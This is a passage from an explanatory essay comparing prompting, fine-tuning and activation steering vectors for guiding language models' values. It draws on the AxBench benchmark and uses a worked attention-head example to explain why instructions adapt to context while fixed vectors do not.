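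Nobody appears to have used Tversky layers to steer values. The closest example is on the poster for *Tversky Neural Networks*, which treats *love* and *like* as sets of features. Removing the features of *like* from *love* leaves a set associated with *adore*, *passion* and *devotion*, but also with *hate*, *despise* and *jealousy*. The remaining features seem to represent strong feeling rather than approval, so, like many steering vectors, they don't cleanly separate what a word describes from the judgment it expresses.

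### What an instruction can do

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of getting Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. A single 0 makes the final score 0, so a vector gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer if it ruins the text.

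Prompting steered best on AxBench, fine-tuning came second, and mean-difference vectors were far behind. A single direction that Wu's team trained on example texts did much better than the mean difference, so part of the gap comes from the way of computing the vector. Mean differences were among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, which again shows that finding a direction is easier than steering with it. Most of the concepts were topics or kinds of text, not values.

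Later comparisons mostly agree, including the tests on size and kind and on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. In one exception, steering at the largest dose Sauter and Schirmer tested changed Llama's moral verdicts more than a system prompt did.

Attention explains much of the advantage. When a model processes a word, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current word. Let o_C be the average over the tokens of the case, o_I the average over the tokens of the instruction, and λ the share of attention that goes to the instruction. Adding the instruction changes the head's output from o_C to

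(1 − λ)o_C + λo_I,

a change of λ(o_I − o_C). All three quantities depend on the current word and on the case. A steering vector adds αv whatever the case is.

In the instruction "report fraud, but keep your friends' secrets", the first half might contribute +1 towards disclosure and the second half −1 (all numbers here are invented). In a case about falsified safety records, an attention head might weight the first half 0.4 and the second 0.1, for a total of +0.3. In a case about a friend's illness, the weights might be reversed, for a total of −0.3. A fixed vector that adds 0.3 in both cases would be right in the first and wrong in the second.

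An instruction at the start of a prompt also affects how the model processes the case. The activation for *colleague* can then reflect whether the colleague has done something that the instruction says to report. A vector that researchers add only after the prompt cannot change that activation.

Prompts have weaknesses too. A user's later message can contradict them, and telling a model to "be slightly more loyal" controls it less precisely than adjusting the strength of a steering vector. Researchers can also combine a prompt with a vector, which worked better than the prompt alone at getting Phi to follow workplace values.
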